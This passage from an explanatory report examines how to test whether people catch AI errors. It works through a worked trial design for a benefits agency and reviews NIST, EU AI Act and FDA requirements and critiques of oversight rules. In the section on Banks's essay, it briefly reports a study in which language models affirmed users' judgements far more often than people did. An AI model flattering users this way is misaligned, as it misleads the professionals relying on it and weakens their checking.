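| Decision quality | Share of final decisions that independent experts consider right, with serious errors counted separately |
| Appropriate reliance | Share of the AI's right answers that people keep, and share of its wrong answers that they correct |
| Time | Minutes from opening a case to finishing it, including checks and later corrections |
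| Workload | Score on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) |
| Understanding | Whether people can explain a decision without the AI and predict where the AI is likely to fail |

NASA-TLX is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the score is

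workload = Σ (times chosen × rating) / 15.

If a reviewer rates mental demand at 80 and the other five scales at 40, and chooses mental demand in all five of the pairs that include it, the score is (5 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 15 ≈ 53. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which gives 47 here. A low score can also mean that the reviewer approved everything without reading it.

Trust questionnaires are popular because they are quick, but they can't replace observing what people do. In Schwartz's interview *Beyond the Benchmark*, the founder of ARIA points out that measuring over-reliance means finding out whether people accept an AI's outputs without question, double-check them or ignore them. Two caseworkers could both rate their trust at 4 out of 5, while one corrects 60% of the AI's errors and the other corrects 10%. A high rating is not a problem in itself, since an accurate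 system deserves trust.

What people say about a system can differ from how they use it. Radiologists, for example, had a lower opinion of advice when it was labelled as AI, but this had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Trust questionnaires are still useful for explaining behaviour, such as when staff ignore good advice because they have heard about an earlier failure.

### A plan for an AI that drafts benefit decisions

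Suppose a government agency with 400 caseworkers decides claims for housing benefit. It is considering an AI that reads each claim and drafts a decision, which a caseworker then approves, edits or rejects. The figures in this example are invented.

The agency first asks caseworkers, managers, claimants and advice charities what worries them. Managers fear that staff will approve drafts without reading them, so the agency will measure how many planted errors get through. The charities fear that the AI will turn down people with incomplete papers, so the agency will count wrongful refusals separately. Through the task analysis, the agency learns that caseworkers phone the employer when two payslips disagree, but the AI uses the newer one. The developers change the software to flag such conflicts. The agency then watches six caseworkers use it and notices that they read the draft before the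 claim, so it has the software show the claim first.

Next, the AI drafts decisions for 1,000 closed claims. Senior assessors decide the same claims independently and find that 12% of the drafts are wrong, compared with 10% of the caseworkers' original decisions. The agency wants to get down to 7%. If caseworkers keep 99% of right drafts and correct a share r of wrong ones, the share of wrong final decisions is

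0.12 × (1 − r) + 0.88 × 0.01.

This equals 7% when r is 49%, so caseworkers have to correct about half of the wrong drafts.

In the planted-error test, 40 caseworkers each review drafts for 50 fictional claims. Six of the drafts (12%) contain the kinds of mistakes the AI made on the closed claims, such as treating weekly pay as monthly. The caseworkers catch 144 of the 240 errors (60%), with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68% after allowing for differences between caseworkers. Even the low end is above 49%, so the agency continues. It runs the AI silently on new claims for four weeks to check that the drafts are ready on time and that their error rate is still about 12%.

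The trial lasts three months. The agency randomly assigns caseworkers, rather than claims, because a caseworker who sees the AI's drafts for some claims may start to handle others differently. The comparison group works as before. Claims go to the next available caseworker in either group, so both groups should get similar claims.

The main outcome is the share of decisions that are wrong about whether a claimant should get the benefit, or how much. Assessors judge a random sample of claims without knowing which group each came from. They don't see the decision letters, because the style could reveal which group used the AI. The agency also records how long claimants wait for the right payment. It tracks appeals too, but not as the main outcome, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

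The trial should be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7%, using the formula from the Penda trial. Without allowing for clustering, each group needs

n₀ = 7.84 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.10 − 0.07)²

= 7.84 × 0.1551 / 0.0009 = 1,351 claims.

The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Claims decided by the same caseworker tend to have similar results, so the agency multiplies this number by the design effect

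D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of claims that assessors check per caseworker, and ρ measures how similar one caseworker's results are to each other. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.02, D is 1.58. Each group needs 1,351 × 1.58 = 2,135 claims, or 72 caseworkers with 30 claims each. To allow for one in ten dropping out, the agency recruits 80 per group, or 160 in total.

Each group needs more than n₀ × ρ = 27 caseworkers, however many claims the assessors check per caseworker, so an office with 40 caseworkers in all could not run this trial alone. The number of caseworkers needed also depends heavily on ρ, which the agency should estimate from past audits. If ρ were 0.05, each group would need 111 caseworkers.

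The trial will still be informative if it finds no difference in errors. The 95% interval would extend about 2.2 percentage points on either side of zero, so the agency could rule out an increase in wrong decisions larger than that. It might then adopt the AI for its speed, but it should decide before the trial how large an increase it is willing to risk.

The agency also sets rules for stopping. If the AI group's share of wrong decisions is at least 5 percentage points higher than the comparison group's halfway through the trial, the agency will stop using the AI. It chose a high threshold because checking results early increases the risk of a false alarm.

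After release, assessors check 200 randomly chosen decisions a month, including drafts that caseworkers approved unchanged. If 7% are wrong, they should find about 14 errors. The agency suspends the AI if they find 24 or more. They would find that many in fewer than one month in 100 if the error rate stayed at 7%, but in about four months out of five if it doubled to 14%. The agency also suspends the AI immediately if a single fault causes wrongful refusals in several claims. One named manager has the authority to suspend it, and caseworkers keep deciding some claims without drafts so that they can take over during a suspension.

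### Cost, delay and outdated models

Checking 4,320 claims at half an hour each would take the agency's assessors 2,160 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Four people worked full-time for over a year on the laboratory trial that gave novices language models. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, according to lessons METR published from a researcher who helped to run it.

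But good benchmarks can be expensive too. METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and models outperform experts on most such benchmarks within months. METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once researchers have recruited participants.

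Delay is harder to deal with, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks are still a good guide to what people can do.

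This works only if a company can undo a release or tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem. A company that lets anyone download a model can't take it back. Waiting for the next trial may also be too risky if the possible harm is severe enough. For the same reason, METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

The benefits agency could similarly keep one version of the model for the three months of the trial, then repeat the tests with closed claims and planted errors whenever the developer updates the model. Repeating only the test with closed claims would not be enough, because a more accurate model can make errors that caseworkers are less likely to catch. The agency would also learn from the trial whether its planted-error test had predicted the real error rate, although a single trial is weak evidence that the test will do so again.

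Trial results can also be a poor guide to long-term use. METR warns that trials may underestimate what a model lets people do, because participants can be slow to learn to use it and others may later build better tools around it. A workplace trial could instead make the AI look better than it is, because caseworkers who know assessors are checking their work may read the drafts more carefully.

### When a cheaper test is enough

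Some questions don't involve users. Holmes and colleagues accept that tests on a computer may be enough to check a system's basic behaviour, such as whether it can read a scanned form. A cheap test can also be enough to reject a system. If caseworkers had caught only 20% of the planted errors, about 10.5% of final decisions would have been wrong, more than without the AI. The agency could then have improved or dropped the software without paying for a trial.

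Approving a system on limited evidence is reasonable when its mistakes are minor, easy to notice and easy to reverse. If the agency used AI only to sort incoming letters, the person who received a misfiled letter would probably notice and pass it on. A short silent run and a count of misfiled letters would be enough. A system that could cause wrongful refusals needs stronger evidence, because a claimant who doesn't appeal may lose their home before anyone discovers the mistake.

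## What standards and laws require

The benefits agency could probably skip both its planted-error test and its trial without breaking any AI law. The main US framework for AI risk is voluntary. The agency's software would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the Act mostly regulates how developers design such systems and how organisations staff them. US medical-device rules come closest to requiring tests with users, but only for certain products.

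| | Who has to comply | What they assess | Proof of human performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI frameworks | Nobody | Context of use, risks, performance and oversight | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Risks, accuracy and the oversight a system needs | Not explicitly |
| US medical-device rules | Device manufacturers | Whether the intended users can use the device safely | Yes, if a mistake in use could cause serious harm |
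| US exemption for decision-support software | Developers who want to stay outside the device rules | Whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation | No |

### NIST's voluntary frameworks

In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical", because their risks and benefits depend partly on who operates them and in what setting. It sorts the work of managing risk into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Several provisions under Map and Measure concern people and context:

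- Map 1.1: document the system's purposes, its types of users and the settings where they will use it.
- Map 2.2: document what the system doesn't know, and how people will use and oversee its output.
- Map 3.4 and 3.5: define, assess and document how operators become proficient and how oversight works.
- Measure 2.2: make sure that evaluations involving people represent the relevant population.
- Measure 2.3: demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment.
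- Measure 4.1: connect the choice of measurements to the deployment context, and consult users and experts in the field.

A team that followed Map 1.1 closely in Thailand would have recorded the poor light and slow internet before Google's eye-screening system arrived. But an organisation can follow all of these provisions without finding out how well people work with its AI. Google could have met Measure 2.3 by running its system on photographs from the clinics, with no nurse present. Measure 2.2 sets a standard for tests with people but doesn't require any. Under Map 3.5, an oversight process could count as "assessed" after a planted-error test, or after a manager had just read the written procedure.

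Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. An agency that skipped its planted-error test would still have to record that it didn't know how many errors got through. The framework doesn't limit how many errors are acceptable, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation.

A NIST appendix on human-AI interaction lists open problems. NIST says that in some tasks that depend on perception, AI can amplify people's biases and make the joint decision more biased than either would have made alone, although well-organised teams can do better than both. NIST also wants more research on whether people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI, and suggests collecting data on how often and why they overrule it. The reasons matter more than the rate, because a low rate doesn't by itself mean that nobody is checking.

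In July 2024, NIST added a companion document on generative AI, AI 600-1. One of its 12 risks is "Human-AI Configuration", which covers automation bias, over-reliance, algorithm aversion, emotional attachment and treating the AI as if it were human. The suggested actions include involving end users in prototyping and testing, tracking the results that people and AI achieve together, and keeping tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the AI. NIST also cautions that a good score on a professional licensing exam doesn't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that profession. Bean and colleagues later found the same with medical exam questions. Like the 2023 framework, these suggestions are voluntary, but they come much closer to calling for evidence about people.

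NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains in use. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction need not affect the provisions on context, but it does affect Govern 3.2, an oversight provision under which organisations define roles in human-AI configurations. Govern 3.2 sits under a heading about workforce diversity, so NIST will have to rewrite the heading or move the provision.

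Newer guidance directly covers how to measure what people achieve. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first draft on how to run uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that federal agencies must now use in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

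### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and some on deployers, the organisations that use it. The duties on oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain purposes in employment, education, migration and essential services, such as software that public authorities use to assess benefit claims.

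These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, like the agency's, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

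Under Article 14, providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
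- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

The list resembles the conditions for oversight in Gaube and colleagues' framework, but it describes what the design must make possible without setting a share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. A provider might try to meet that duty with a warning in the manual, but the experiment on such warnings suggests this would do little to help people judge how often the AI is wrong.

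Article 14 also leaves out the rejection of good advice, which was common at Penda, though it mentions over-reliance. AI 600-1 covers both.

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and the oversight measures the system needs. Knowing an AI's accuracy can help people decide how much to rely on it, but the figure in the instructions will usually be a model metric from the provider's own tests. The figure can also go out of date, as the advertised accuracy did in the heart-sound experiment.

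Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system as the instructions describe, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The article doesn't mention review time. A manager who gives a trained and authorised reviewer six seconds per output has arguably failed to provide the "necessary support", but a regulator or court would have to interpret "support" to include time.

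For most stand-alone systems, providers check their own compliance. Their technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, which is different from evidence that those measures work. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could still support requiring such evidence. If a regulator asked for it, the best evidence would be a test in which people had overseen the system effectively.

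One provision goes further and specifies how many people must check. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, the deployer may not act until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. The rule sets no minimum accuracy for either person, and it has exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a face that closely resembles the suspect's tends to fool both people.

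Harmonised standards could settle how much evidence providers need. These are European technical standards that turn the Act's requirements into concrete steps. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards, including one on human oversight, and missed the original deadline of April 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the standards first. The oversight standard might require tests with users, which would be much more than the Act's wording demands. If it requires only a stop button, a clear display and a training plan, providers will in practice only have to document that oversight is "effective".

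### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for years asked for tests with users for medical devices in general, not just those that use AI. Federal rules require manufacturers to validate that a device meets its users' needs. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, which isn't binding, describes how to do this. The manufacturer identifies the device's users, the places they will use it and its critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm. It then runs a validation test in which participants who represent the intended users perform every critical task with the final design, in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users.

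This test provides limited evidence of human performance. It is meant to find dangerous design flaws, so researchers watch for mistakes and ask participants why they made them, but it can't measure precisely how often mistakes happen. With 15 participants, researchers have a 79% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in ten and a 54% chance of seeing one that affects one in twenty. Even if all 15 notice an error planted in an AI's output, up to about 18% of users could still miss it, at 95% confidence.

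The scope of the test also depends on which tasks count as critical. Unless the maker of the X-ray model lists noticing a wrong result as a critical task, it could test only whether doctors understand the display. The test could also miss the two-hour delay that made the model useless in the hospital, if researchers gave participants the result immediately.

In 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from these requirements. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The X-ray model does not qualify because it analyses images. A tool that comments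 on a doctor's notes, as AI Consult does, might qualify in the US if it explained its advice well enough.

The condition about independent review concerns a product's design and purpose. The developer has to make review possible, but nobody has to show that doctors review anything or that they catch mistakes when they do. A product can therefore go without user testing on the assumption that its users can check it, even though user testing could examine that assumption. Explanations don't make the assumption safe, as the melanoma experiment showed for laypeople.

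The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, and lawyers disagree about how much changed. Under the 2022 version, automation bias and time pressure could disqualify software from counting as mere decision support. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed that discussion, and concludes that more software will escape the device rules. However, National Law Review points out that the FDA now considers the level of automation and time pressure when judging whether a professional can independently review the recommendation. One passage of the guidance still excludes software for time-critical decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation. Moving these factors to the condition about review makes sense, since a hurried doctor has less chance to check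 a recommendation, but developers still have to guess how much weight the FDA will give the factors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a rule relying on people to catch an AI's errors may be worse than no rule if people often can't catch them. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government and found that they assume, without evidence, that people can provide this oversight, though research suggested that they mostly can't. The policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid blame when the algorithms cause harm.

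The benefits agency shows how this could happen. Its AI drafts are wrong 12% of the time and its caseworkers are wrong 10% of the time, so the agency would struggle to defend using the AI alone. Under an oversight rule, it could respond that a caseworker checks every draft. But if caseworkers corrected only 10% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 1% of the right ones, 11.7% of final decisions would be wrong. Claimants would be worse off than before, and the agency could blame the caseworker who approved the draft.

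Green proposes replacing this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. For the benefits agency, this would mean publishing the results of its planted-error test before adopting the software, when the public could still reject it.

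Green's demand for evidence seems right, and later experiments on overseers have mostly strengthened the case for it. But a small office can't run a large enough trial alone, and if every update to a model needed new evidence and a new vote, agencies would be stuck with old models. The rule would also hold AI to a standard that existing practice doesn't have to meet. A planted-error test would be a reasonable minimum, because it is much cheaper than a trial and tests the assumption Green criticises. A democratic vote is a way to decide whether a government should use an algorithm for a given purpose even if overseers catch its errors, though it can't establish whether they do.

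Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that decision-makers should commit in advance to following the AI, because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. This is a good argument where the AI is known to be better than people on difficult cases. Without that evidence, the commitment would also require people to follow the AI when it is confidently wrong.

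### Appeals and accountability

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that catching errors is only one purpose of a human check. Someone who loses their housing benefit needs to be able to put their case to a person who can listen and change the decision, and they may know something that was never in the file. EU data-protection law already gives people the right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the right to contest them. A human check also identifies an official who has to explain what happened.

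This reply supports appeals more convincingly than it supports having someone approve every draft. The two are easy to confuse. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that terms such as "human in the loop" and "human oversight" have become "vexingly ambiguous". An agency can exploit that ambiguity by presenting a routine signature as a safeguard. An appeals officer who reopens the file and hears the claimant provides contestability even if no one reviewed the original decision, while a caseworker who approves 100 drafts a day provides little because the claimant never speaks to them.

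Appeals need testing too, because the officer sees a decision that someone has already made and may correct it too little, as the Greek teachers did with harsh grades. NIST's framework recommends that organisations give people ways to report problems and appeal, and build that feedback into their evaluation metrics. An agency could do this by sending some fictional wrongful refusals through its appeals process and counting how many the officers reverse. Accountability also depends on someone having the power to change or stop the system.

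### Oversight as a relationship between people

Article 14 and most of its critics focus on one person and one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on the relationships that professionals who use an AI have with each other, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on research in fields such as radiology, policing and law suggesting that expertise develops through interaction with others and isn't simply something an individual has. If so, an organisation can't create a good overseer just by training someone and giving them a stop button.

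Banks expects AI to weaken these relationships. A risk score or a fluent answer can seem so certain that a professional no longer asks a colleague for a second opinion. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and worries that professionals who get used to this will tolerate less criticism from each other. As a remedy, she wants professionals and developers to work together on tasks such as correcting data and monitoring models.

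Her essay is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether AI reduces consultation at work or whether more consultation leads people to catch more errors. But it offers a plausible explanation for some of the failures in experiments. If the doctors in the heart-sound study had compared notes, they might have noticed that they were all disagreeing with the AI more often. Encouragement from colleagues may also have helped Penda's officers resolve more alerts.

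Discussion can also spread a mistake if a confident colleague persuades the others to trust a faulty system. The benefits agency could find out which effect is stronger by having some caseworkers in its planted-error test work alone and letting others consult each other. It would compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct drafts each rejected and how long the work took.
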